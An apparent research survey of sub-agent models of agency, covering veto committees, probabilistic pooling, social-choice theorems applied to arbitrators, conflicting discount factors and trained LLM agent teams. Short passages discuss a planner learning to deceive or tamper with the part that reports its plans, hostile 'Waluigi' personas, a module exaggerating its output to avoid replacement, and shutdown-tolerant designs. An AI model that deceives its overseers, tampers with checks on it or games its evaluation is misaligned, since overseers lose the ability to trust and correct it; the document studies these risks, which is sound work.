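They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, because both prefer pepperoni. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they have an anchovy pizza, they keep it.

Every swap this committee accepts makes at least one member better off and neither worse off, so nobody can exploit it with a series of swaps that brings it back to where it started. Yet no utility function describes its choices, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

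Wentworth also shows the reverse, that any agent whose preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles has exactly the preferences of some committee with vetoes. Each member ranks the options, and the committee accepts a change only if it moves no member down their ranking. His main example is a financial market. Traders accept only deals that suit them, so the market is hard to exploit. But its later choices depend on which traders have become rich, so it can hold different portfolios at the same prices. Wentworth suggests that people, whose choices also depend on their history, may be better described as committees than as single maximisers.

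The construction works for any preferences without cycles, including those of someone who just hasn't made up their mind, so it can't show whether an agent has real sub-agents. The result also depends mostly on the veto rule. A group that decided by majority, or by the largest expected loss as in W-learning, could behave quite differently.

### Why the committee might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members with vetoes can do better by signing a contract, and that such contracts turn the committee into a single maximiser.

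For example, suppose the committee has the utilities above and starts with mushroom 25% of the time and anchovy 75% of the time. It then gets one offer, which is anchovy if it holds mushroom and pepperoni if it holds anchovy. Without a contract, someone vetoes the offer in either case.

| Agreement | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.25 | 2.50 |
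| Only John gives up his veto | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one third | 2.75 | 1.50 |

David would reject a contract in which both give up their vetoes, and John would reject one in which only John gives up his. But both gain if they draw lots when they sign, so that David has a one in three chance of losing his veto. The committee then gets anchovy 75% of the time, as before, but pepperoni in effect replaces mushroom.

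Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works in general. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. In that case, a lottery can shift some probability from the worse option to the better one without changing how often the third occurs. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, the options fall into ranked groups, and a utility function can describe the agent's choices. A committee that keeps making worthwhile contracts should therefore end up as a single utility maximiser.

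Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a finished proof, and they list several of its assumptions. One is that the members agree about which offers are likely. If David and John disagree, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, although they might then gain by betting with each other, as the parties in Critch's model do. Another is that the members, oddly, look ahead when they sign the contract but judge each later swap only by its immediate result. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members could instead compare the long-run values of the options, but these values change over time, so the contract would have to specify a whole policy.

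The assumption that the contract binds seems the most demanding. In the example, once David and John have drawn lots, one of them always wishes he hadn't signed. If David loses his veto, he expects 2.25 instead of the 2.50 he would have had without a contract. If he keeps it, John expects 1.00 instead of 1.25. Companies can rely on courts to enforce such a deal, but sub-agents inside one mind need some other mechanism, which the argument doesn't supply.

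*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Suppose a single agent with the committee's preferences holds a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. If it plans ahead, it won't keep the mushroom, because it prefers pepperoni and can get it. It accepts the anchovy and can then stop or swap again. Either way, it doesn't end up with a pizza it likes less than another it could have had, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

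John can't safely follow the same plan, because once the committee has anchovy, David will veto the pepperoni. So the case for contracts is stronger for a group of self-interested members than for one agent with gaps in its preferences. The distinction matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down. If every system with gaps had a reason to fill them, this design would be unstable.

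### Agents as probability distributions

Kulveit's requirement that every level use the same kind of object rules out the veto committee, whose members have utility functions while the whole has none. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet the requirement by treating every agent, large or small, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The more an agent favours an outcome, the more probability it gives it. The whole combines its members by weighted logarithmic pooling:

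P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, the weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the results add up to 1. The rule amounts to a weighted average of the members' log-probabilities. Haarnoja and colleagues combine policies in the same way when they average soft Q-values, because each of their policies is proportional to the exponential of its Q-values. Logarithmic pooling also gives every member with a positive weight a kind of veto, because if that member gives an outcome zero probability, the whole does too.

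Lee and colleagues measure a member's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gives to whatever happens. Member i gains from joining if

Σ P(o) × log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) × log Pᵢ(o)

where both sums run over all outcomes. The left side is its expected welfare when the whole decides, and the right side is its expected welfare when it decides alone.

Suppose two sub-agents with equal weights both strongly favour sausage pizza, but one also somewhat likes mushroom and the other somewhat likes anchovy. The numbers come from a construction in a proof by Lee and colleagues.

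| | First sub-agent | Second sub-agent | Logarithmic pool | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Mushroom | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Anchovy | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Expected welfare of each sub-agent | −0.33 when alone | −0.33 when alone | −0.20 | −0.56 |

Both sub-agents gain from the logarithmic pool, because it raises the probability of sausage, their shared favourite, from 89.9% to 97.8%. The plain average makes both worse off, since it leaves sausage at 89.9% and raises the probability of each one's least favourite topping from 0.1% to about 5%. Lee and colleagues prove that a plain average can never benefit some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are. They compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random, the rule under which the countries in Jørgensen and colleagues' work did not behave like agents.

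With only two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling can't make two members with different probabilities both better off. If one gives the first outcome 60% and the other gives it 90%, the equal-weight pool gives it about 79%. The first member gains about 0.08, but the second loses about 0.25 because the pool gives its favoured outcome a lower probability than it does. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, some groups can be pooled so that every member gains, but others can't, whatever the weights.

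The meaning of these gains is less clear. In the example, the first sub-agent could raise its own welfare to −0.11 without a partner by always choosing sausage. Pooling helps mainly because it makes the choice more decisive, and the theory doesn't explain why a member that values decisiveness would act at random when alone. Lee and colleagues chose log-probability because developers train language models to give high probability to the text in their data. But a model can predict an outcome without favouring it, so treating its predictions as preferences is an assumption.

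Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be split into any number of different sub-agents that reproduce it exactly when pooled, and that replacing a member of a larger group with its sub-agents doesn't change the group's behaviour. However, a member can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses. If an agent can be split into sub-agents that all gain from pooling, so can every sufficiently similar agent. But sub-agents that are near-copies of the whole can't all gain.

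Splitting an agent is so easy that it can't identify the agent's real parts. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability could consist of two mild sub-agents that choose left 60% and 40% of the time, or two extreme ones that choose left 99% and 1% of the time. Both pairs pool to 50–50. Lee and colleagues accept that their sub-agents need not correspond to any mechanism a researcher could find inside a network.

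They also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Some users of language models have noticed that training a model to be helpful can make a hostile persona easier to bring out. Lee and colleagues prove that if the helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, an opposed persona must gain weight too, unless other helpful ones lose it. This result depends mainly on the limit on overall change, which means that something has to offset the extra helpfulness. If training can change the model's behaviour substantially, no offset is needed.

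### Conflict between the parts

The members that Lee and colleagues describe do not scheme against one another. Ngo's research group within MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, has also begun to study sub-agents that do. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, one of the group's projects treats a person's past, present and future selves as game players whose interests only partly coincide.

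*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* (2026) describes preferences as sub-agents that compete for attention. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. These preferences rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whichever one loses survives as guilt, and it may regain some influence later by leading him to donate to an animal charity or be especially kind to his relatives. A comment on the essay points out that one sub-agent can have an advantage over another. When someone has a hangover, the sub-agent that wants to drink less has a reason to commit to doing so, while the one that wants to drink doesn't plan far enough ahead to resist. The long-term motive should therefore win eventually, but many people keep drinking for years.

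Conflict between sub-agents may even help the agent as a whole. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants to feel successful and so avoids applying to a prestigious university that might reject her. She also wants her friend to think she is successful, which pushes her to apply. Neither goal is to actually succeed, but together they make success more likely than the first would alone. So far this is a hypothesis with one invented example, and if Alice's friend were impressed only by people who never fail, the second goal would make the problem worse.

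Steven Byrnes gives a more practical reason why one agent might contain parts with different goals. A young bird has to learn to sing and decide how long to practise. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song is good, but the part that allocates time should find practice more rewarding when the song is bad, because that is when practice is most useful. No single reward can serve both purposes, and real birds' brains appear to use separate signals.

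Separate rewards can also protect an agent from wishful thinking. If the reward that guides a camper's actions also trained the camper's perception, a fright from a large spider might teach the camper not to notice spiders. For the same reason, Byrnes would reward the communicating part of an AI system only for being clear and honest, not for advancing the system's main project. Otherwise, a system rewarded for inventing a better solar panel might learn to mislead people whenever that helped the invention.

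The danger is that such parts may work against each other. A walker who knows that a footbridge is safe may still turn back because another part of the brain reacts to it as a threat. In a capable AI system, the planning part might learn to deceive or tamper with the part that reports its plans. Byrnes thinks a divided system can still be stable. A person can own a chess program that cares only about chess, for example, and the program is harmless because it is not a powerful agent. He expects a risky period in training when the planner is already capable enough to undermine the checks on it but does not yet have the right goals, and he wants designers to make that period as short as possible.

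### One part with goals, and the rest as tools

Sceptics reply that a mind can have many parts without containing many agents. A biologist who uses a program to predict how a protein folds has not formed a coalition with it. An AI system could likewise have one planner that holds the goals, checks whether they have been met, and hands out subtasks too small to need goals of their own. Dietterich's taxi, whose driving subtask needs only a target location, is close to this design. One reader of Kulveit's dialogue adds that the idea of the mind as a group of agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and expects that the parts of early human-level AI systems won't behave much like agents either.

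The strongest reply to the coalition view is that specialisation explains most of what sub-agents are supposed to explain. A mind that can move only limited information between its parts has good reason to specialise them, but they can all still serve one goal, as the modules of the insect-inspired controller do.

Still, a part that starts as a tool may come to act as if it had a goal. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* describes an agent that differentiates f + g by having one part differentiate f and another g. Both parts are tools, with no goals of their own. But suppose the agent would like the derivative to be large, and keeps whichever parts seem most useful. A part that overestimates its answer may then displace the other and take over both jobs. It now behaves as if it wanted to be kept, although nobody gave it that goal. If the agent instead checked the answers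 and kept the most accurate parts, a part would gain nothing by exaggerating.

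## Whether sub-agents' preferences can be compared and combined consistently

Lee and colleagues can pool their sub-agents because each one's probabilities add up to 1, which puts them all on a common scale. Q-values have no common scale because their size depends on the units in which a designer wrote the rewards, so the choice of units can determine what the central agent does.

Suppose two sub-agents value two actions as follows:

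| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent | 3 | 1 |
| Second sub-agent | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 |
| Sum if the second sub-agent's values are ten times larger | 3 | 11 |

An arbitrator that adds the values takes the first action with the original numbers and the second action with the larger ones. The second sub-agent would behave the same way in both cases if it had sole control, so we can't tell from that behaviour which numbers are right.

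Sub-agents' preferences are hard to compare when their rewards are on different scales. Simpkins and Isbell point out that earlier work on modular systems avoided this reward-scale problem because a single team wrote all the modules and could match their rewards. When different people write the modules, an arbitrator could try to ignore the size of the rewards, but a theorem about voting limits how well that can work.

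### Arrow's theorem applied to arbitrators

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied how a society could turn its members' rankings of several options into one collective ranking. In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied his theorem to arbitrators by treating an agent as a society of sub-agents and its actions as the options. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions that an ideal arbitrator would meet. Stated for pairs of actions, as the proof requires, they are:

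- Universality: the arbitrator can handle any possible set of sub-agents.
- Unanimity: if every sub-agent prefers action A to action B, the arbitrator ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the arbitrator's ranking of A and B depends only on how the sub-agents value A and B, and not on their values for any other action.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one sub-agent's Q-values does not change the arbitrator's ranking.
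- Non-dictatorship: no sub-agent gets its way every time, whatever the others prefer.

No arbitrator can meet all five conditions if there are three or more actions. With two actions and an odd number of sub-agents, majority voting meets them all. The rabbit has four actions, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, universality covers any coherent individual preferences, so the difficulty arises even if each sub-agent is consistent on its own.

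Arrow's original theorem concerned only rankings, whereas Q-values also show how strongly a sub-agent prefers one action to another. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a later version of the theorem in which this extra information makes no difference unless the strengths are comparable across sub-agents. When the arbitrator compares two actions, independence lets it use only each sub-agent's Q-values for those two actions, say 3 and 1. Multiplying those numbers by a positive amount and adding a constant can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 100 and 0. If no such change is allowed to affect the arbitrator's decision, the arbitrator can use only the order.

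This version requires the arbitrator to ignore added constants as well as multiplication. That is reasonable in a task that never ends, where such constants don't affect a sub-agent's preferences.

### How a voting cycle leads to a dictator

Suppose the rabbit has a third sub-agent that looks for a mate, and the three rank the available moves as follows:

| Sub-agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
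|---|---|---|---|
| Food | East | North | West |
| Wolf | North | West | East |
| Mate | West | East | North |

Two of the three sub-agents prefer east to north, two prefer north to west, and two prefer west to east. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which no move ranks highest.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses the same pattern of rankings to discuss people who rate a language model's answers. Suppose 30% of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 wins if only first choices count. If the least popular first choice is dropped and its supporters' votes move to their second choice, answer 1 wins with 55%, even though 70% of raters prefer answer 3 to answer 1.

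Arrow's theorem covers every rule, not just majority voting, and one proof of it relies on a cycle like the rabbit's. Suppose the food and wolf sub-agents always prevail when they agree. Both prefer north to west, so the arbitrator ranks north above west. If it ranks east below north, the wolf sub-agent has overruled the other two, which both prefer east to north. If it ranks east level with or above north, then east is also above west, and the food sub-agent has overruled the other two, which both prefer west to east.

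Either way, one sub-agent has prevailed alone. Independence means it would prevail on that pair of moves whatever the sub-agents thought of the third, and a further step in the proof extends its power to every pair, making it a dictator. With more sub-agents, the proof starts from the whole group, which must prevail when it is unanimous, and splits the winning group repeatedly until one member remains.

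The theorem shows that every arbitrator fails for some set of sub-agents, but an arbitrator may never fail for a particular set. The theorem also assumes that the arbitrator ranks all the actions, although the central agent needs only one. None of the five conditions involves the central reward, so an arbitrator that breaks one of them may still produce the best possible policy. Adding up Sarsa values produces that policy when the sub-agents' rewards share a scale and sum to the central reward.

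Mishra concludes that no voting rule can democratically align a model with everyone, and recommends that developers publish the rule they use. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem proves only that every rule has some flaw. Some flaws matter much less than others, depending on the task.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Designers most often give up scale invariance and assume that the sub-agents' values are comparable. Hall and colleagues set out which rules fit which kinds of comparison. They write about people sharing a resource, but the same mathematics applies to sub-agents.

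| What the designer can compare across sub-agents | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which sub-agent is worse off, but not by how much | Maximise the value of the worst-off sub-agent |
| The sizes of gains and losses | Maximise a weighted sum |
| Both gains and overall levels | Maximise the average, with an adjustment for inequality |

The first rule also requires a principle that favours worse-off members. The rules can select different actions even when the scales match. In the opening example, the first action has the higher sum, 3 to 2. The worst-off rule selects the second action, because that action gives each sub-agent 1, while the first gives one of them 0.

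Hall and colleagues want designers to say which comparisons they are relying on. Whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss is partly a moral question. With sub-agents, a designer who knows the central reward can treat this as a question of fact, because the answer depends on how much each sub-agent's success adds to that reward.

Simpkins and Isbell instead give up non-dictatorship. They regard Arbi-Q's arbitrator as a special sub-agent that always gets its way. "Dictator" is slightly misleading, since the arbitrator is not one of the sub-agents that originally disagreed. It avoids the problem by using new information, the central reward.

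A designer might prefer to divide power by giving each sub-agent the final say over the choices that concern it most. A theorem by economist Amartya Sen, which Mishra also discusses, shows that this can conflict with unanimity. Suppose the food sub-agent prefers north, then east, then west, while the wolf sub-agent prefers west, then north, then east. The food sub-agent decides between east and west and chooses east, while the wolf sub-agent decides between west and north and chooses west. But both prefer north to east, so every move loses to another. Arbi-Q avoids this because it puts one sub-agent in charge of the whole decision.

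Giving up independence allows the arbitrator to adjust each sub-agent's scale by looking at its values for other actions. An obvious method is to divide each sub-agent's values by their range. Hall and colleagues show what can go wrong, using costs, so that lower numbers are better:

| Option | Costs to the two members | Total after dividing by the ranges | Total if the third option's costs become 1 and 8 |
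|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Second | 4 and 2 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Third | 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.67 |

At first both ranges are 2 and all three options tie. When the third option changes, the ranges become 3 and 6, and the first option beats the second even though neither has changed. The second member has lost influence because its worst option is now worse. The doomsday action had the same effect in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting.

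A more controlled way to relax independence is to let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark, such as the outcome if the system does nothing. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the arbitrator multiplies together each sub-agent's gain over the benchmark and takes the action with the highest product. In the opening example, suppose the benchmark is worth 0 to the first sub-agent and −1 to the second. The first action scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the second scores 1 × 2 = 2. Multiplying the second sub-agent's values by ten changes the scores to 30 and 20, so the first action still wins.

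The result now depends on the benchmark instead of the scale. If the benchmark were worth −0.2 to the second sub-agent, the scores would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 1 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the second action would win. Every sub-agent must also find the benchmark worse than any real option. Hall and colleagues say that engineers usually have a suitable benchmark, such as a minimal level of service. In their example of solar-power producers on an overloaded grid, the benchmark is a complete shutdown of everyone's supply.

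Universality is the easiest condition to give up when a designer knows which sub-agents will take part. In the rabbit's voting cycle, each of the three moves is some sub-agent's last choice. If any three moves include one that no sub-agent ranks last, and the number of sub-agents is odd, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. For example, sub-agents choosing between slow, medium and fast may disagree about the best speed, but none is likely to rank medium last.

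Designers can also limit the kinds of goals. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), selfish policies bid against one another, and goals can appear or disappear while the system runs. All the goals belong to one family, such as reaching particular places, which probably makes the bids easier to compare than bids from a food sub-agent and a wolf sub-agent.

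Hall and colleagues show that designers can give up unanimity by accident. Suppose one option gives two members losses of 1 and 2, and another gives them losses of 3 each. A designer who minimises the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would choose the second option because its losses are equal, although both members are worse off.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that always give the same result for the same votes, which excludes random selection, as Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* explains. An arbitrator could therefore avoid the theorem by picking a sub-agent at random and taking its favourite action. The scale of each sub-agent's values would not matter, and no sub-agent would always win. But like Arbi-Q, this arbitrator always takes some sub-agent's favourite action, so it misses compromises that are nobody's favourite. Picking a new sub-agent at every step can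 also make the rabbit turn back and forth. Picking once per episode prevents that, but then the rabbit ignores all its other goals until the episode ends.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights

John Harsanyi's theorem gives the main argument for a weighted sum. It assumes that each sub-agent, and the central agent too, ranks uncertain prospects by their expected value. It adds a condition called Pareto indifference, which says that if every sub-agent is indifferent between two prospects, the central agent is indifferent as well. The central agent's value for any prospect p must then have the form

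V(p) = c + w₁ × V₁(p) + w₂ × V₂(p) + …

where c is a constant and the weights w are the same for every prospect.

An example shows why the central agent must combine the sub-agents' values by adding them. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the food sub-agent and 0 to the wolf sub-agent, a second is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 5 to each. A coin toss between the first two plans is also worth 5 to each on average, so both sub-agents are indifferent between the toss and the third plan, and the central agent must be too. Since it ranks prospects by expected value, it values the toss at the average of its values for the first two plans, so it must give the third plan that same value.

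The common objection that the third plan is better because it leaves nobody with nothing applies to sub-agents only if the central reward is higher for balanced outcomes. In that case, a designer can build the balance into the sub-agents' own rewards, as Dulberg and colleagues did by squaring each level's distance from its target.

Building balance into the arbitrator instead can make the central agent inconsistent. If the agent maximises the product of the sub-agents' expected values, it scores the first two plans at 0 and the coin toss at 25. It therefore tosses the coin, but the toss selects a plan that it scores at 0, so it has reason to toss again.

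It could avoid this by computing the product for each outcome before averaging, which scores the toss at 0. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that neither approach is enough, because effects that a weighted sum can't capture may occur on several timescales within one problem. For example, an animal might need water every day but a balanced diet only over a week.

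Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't specify them, so it doesn't solve the reward-scale problem. If a designer multiplies one sub-agent's values by ten, dividing its weight by ten leaves the central agent's preferences unchanged. As Hall and colleagues put it, comparisons between the parties enter through the weights.

A designer who knows the central reward can sometimes calculate them. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf sub-agent's rewards by ten, the plain sum no longer matched the central reward, but a weighted sum still did:

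central reward = 0.5 + (10 × food reward + wolf reward) / 22

This reproduces the original central reward exactly. Without a known central reward, the weights must be chosen another way. Van Seijen and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand for Ms. Pac-Man, and Hall and colleagues suggest basing them on entitlements, priority levels or the number of people each party represents.

Sometimes no weighted sum of the sub-agents' rewards matches the central reward. Suppose the central reward is 1 if the rabbit both eats and escapes, and 0 otherwise. Each sub-agent is indifferent between an even chance of doing both or neither and an even chance of only eating or only escaping. The central reward averages 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Pareto indifference fails here, so the theorem does not apply, and a designer needs a method that works directly with the combined goal.

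The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Critch's bargain, the parties have different beliefs, so the weights change over time. Pitis showed that the weights also have to change when the sub-agents discount the future at different rates.

### A procrastinator made of two consistent sub-agents

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. A play sub-agent gets a reward of 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5, so it cares mostly about today. A work sub-agent gets 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The central agent adds up their values.

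| Plan | Value to the play sub-agent | Value to the work sub-agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The third plan is best, so the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, and the third plan is again best. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the first plan and the worst of the four.

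A one-day delay changes which activity contributes more to the sum. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work. When tomorrow arrives, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3, so the central agent's preference reverses even though each sub-agent always prefers its own activity.

Foresight would not help an agent without memory. Today's choice doesn't affect what is possible tomorrow, so whatever the agent expects to do later, playing today adds 0.2 to the total. The agent could avoid procrastinating with a fixed rule to work every day, but that would earn 3.00 instead of the best plan's 3.20. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

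### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proved that the example reflects a general conflict between four requirements:

- Rational preferences: the sub-agents and the central agent rank uncertain prospects by expected value.
- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers one plan to another for the time after its next action, it still prefers that plan once it has taken the action.
- Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
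- Two technical conditions: the method works for any sub-agents that are rational and dynamically consistent, including those with different discount factors, and every sub-agent has some influence.

If there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, no central agent can meet all these requirements while ignoring the past. This holds even if its discount factor can vary with the state and the action.

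The proof compares two ways of calculating the same quantity. Take two plans for the time after the next action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values for the two sub-agents. By Harsanyi's theorem, the central agent adds the sub-agents' values with fixed weights. Seen from before the action, the difference between the plans is therefore

w₁ × γ₁ × D₁ + w₂ × γ₂ × D₂

because each sub-agent discounts its own part. But dynamic consistency also gives the central agent a discount factor γ of its own, which makes the difference

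γ × (w₁ × D₁ + w₂ × D₂)

The two results must agree for every pair of plans. If only the first sub-agent is indifferent between the plans, D₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If only the second is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. Both conditions can hold only if the two sub-agents have the same discount factor. The procrastinator would need a discount factor of 0.5 for choices that affect only play and 0.9 for choices that affect only work.

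The proof that summed Sarsa values lead to the best policy assumes that all sub-agents share a discount factor. Pitis's theorem shows this assumption is necessary if the sub-agents' goals can conflict in any way and the agent has no memory.

### Remembering the past with one number per sub-agent

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each sub-agent's weight by that sub-agent's discount factor. This adds only one number per sub-agent to the state, whereas remembering the full history would make the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length.

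The procrastinator starts with both weights at 1, so play is worth 0.5, work is worth 0.3, and it plays. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the procrastinator works. Play's relative weight keeps falling, so the procrastinator works from then on, as planned.

The agent is now consistent because it permanently follows the preferences it had on the first day. After ten steps, the play sub-agent's weight relative to the work sub-agent's is (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.003. The agent would then choose a day of play only if it were worth more than 107, instead of 0.5. Pitis sees this as a serious problem, especially for a system that serves several generations of people, since later generations would have to follow the priorities of the first.

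One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, which makes the procrastinator play once in each period. Pitis prefers "historical discounting", which gradually moves the weights back towards their starting values:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × starting weight

Here γᵢ is the sub-agent's discount factor, γ is the central agent's, and η is a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows its first day's preferences forever if η = 1 and ignores the past if η = 0.

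Pitis tested this on an agent whose tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually loses interest in constant play and comes to value occasional play, which brings a reward only after a break.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
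| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the agent eventually adopts its new tastes, which slightly violates dynamic consistency. Judged by its first-day standards, it loses only 0.002, because those standards give little weight to anything 50 steps away.

### Later results on different discount factors

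*Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) completes a result that Arrow had described. It concerns people who choose an environmental policy together and all have different discount factors. If the policy depends only on the current state, and any state can follow any other, then a Pareto-optimal policy must be the favourite policy of one of them.

In Pitis's example of this result, an agent that tosses a coin each day to choose between work and play has an expected value of 0.5 for the play sub-agent and 1.5 for the work sub-agent. Playing once and then always working also gives the play sub-agent 0.5 but gives the work sub-agent 2.7, so the coin toss is not Pareto-optimal. The only Pareto-optimal policies without memory are "always play" and "always work", and each is the policy that one sub-agent prefers most.

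Milgrom's proof uses the same shifting weights as Pitis's remedy. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' values. As time passes, the weights of less patient parties shrink relative to those of more patient ones. To be Pareto-optimal, a policy that ignores the date must therefore maximise the sum under both today's weights and those of the distant future, when only the most patient party with any weight still counts. The result fails if the state reveals the date, because the policy can then favour impatient parties early and patient ones later.

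Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show how to compute such a policy. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can pay $1 million each to expand it, after which each earns $6 million a year. Their rewards are identical, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Bahmani and colleagues' formula gives these values, in millions of dollars:

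| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years, which is neither owner's favourite. An agent that can't count the years could instead expand with a one-in-four chance each year, which gives a total of 13.67.

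Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best policy needs no memory beyond a count of the steps taken so far. This fits Pitis's remedy, because if each sub-agent's discount factor γᵢ is constant, its weight after t steps is its starting weight times γᵢᵗ. After enough steps, the policy always follows the most patient sub-agent and uses the others' preferences only to break ties.

The switch comes late when the discount factors are close together. Suppose an action gives a less patient party a gain 1,000 times as large as a more patient party's loss. If their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, the loss outweighs the gain after 12 steps. If the factors are 0.98 and 0.99, this takes about 680 steps.

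Unless the discount factors are extremely close, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. Finding the best policy without memory, and so without a step counter, is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Leaving out the step counter also lowers the total value.

Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" discount factor that everyone should use, which would remove the conflict. It is hard to say what that would be for people with different degrees of patience. A designer who trains sub-agents for a known central reward can simply give them all that reward's discount factor. Someone who combines finished modules may not be able to do this, because changing a module's discount factor can change its Q-values and highest-valued actions, and the module would have to relearn them.

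## Whether teams of language-model agents follow the central agent's goal

Teams of language models seem to avoid most conflicts over reward scales and discount factors, because developers usually judge the whole team by one result and often build it from copies of one model. A central agent splits the task among sub-agents, much as a manager does in hierarchical learning. It is natural to expect the team to behave well if every model behaves well alone.

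Much of the evidence from 2026 contradicts this expectation, but nearly all of it concerns models that share a goal and differ only in their roles, rather than sub-agents with different rewards.

### Training the agent that assigns the work

In *HARNESS-RL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to answer questions that need several searches. The central agent sees the question, its running notes and whatever the sub-agents send back. At each turn it chooses whether to reason, dispatch a subtask or summarise, and then writes the details. One sub-agent searches Wikipedia and a database of linked facts, and another composes the answer. Each sub-agent works on its subtask in a separate context, so it doesn't see everything the central agent sees.

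The team attempts each training question four times. Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely the words of its answer match the correct answer, or 0 if the output breaks the required format. The training program subtracts the average of the four rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 become about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The program applies each attempt's scaled reward to everything the central agent wrote during that attempt, plus a smaller adjustment for the quality of each decision.

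By default, only the central agent learns, and the frozen sub-agents count as part of its environment. *E3-Orch* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with a reward that also favours low cost and well-formed plans. When Jiang and colleagues trained the sub-agents too, they gave them the same reward as the central agent, based on the final answer. So a sub-agent that searched well could lose reward because the central agent ignored what it found.

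The table shows average scores out of 100 over seven question-answering tests, for two sizes of model.

| System | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 27.65 | 33.55 |
| Harness-RL with ordinary updates | 41.04 | 46.22 |
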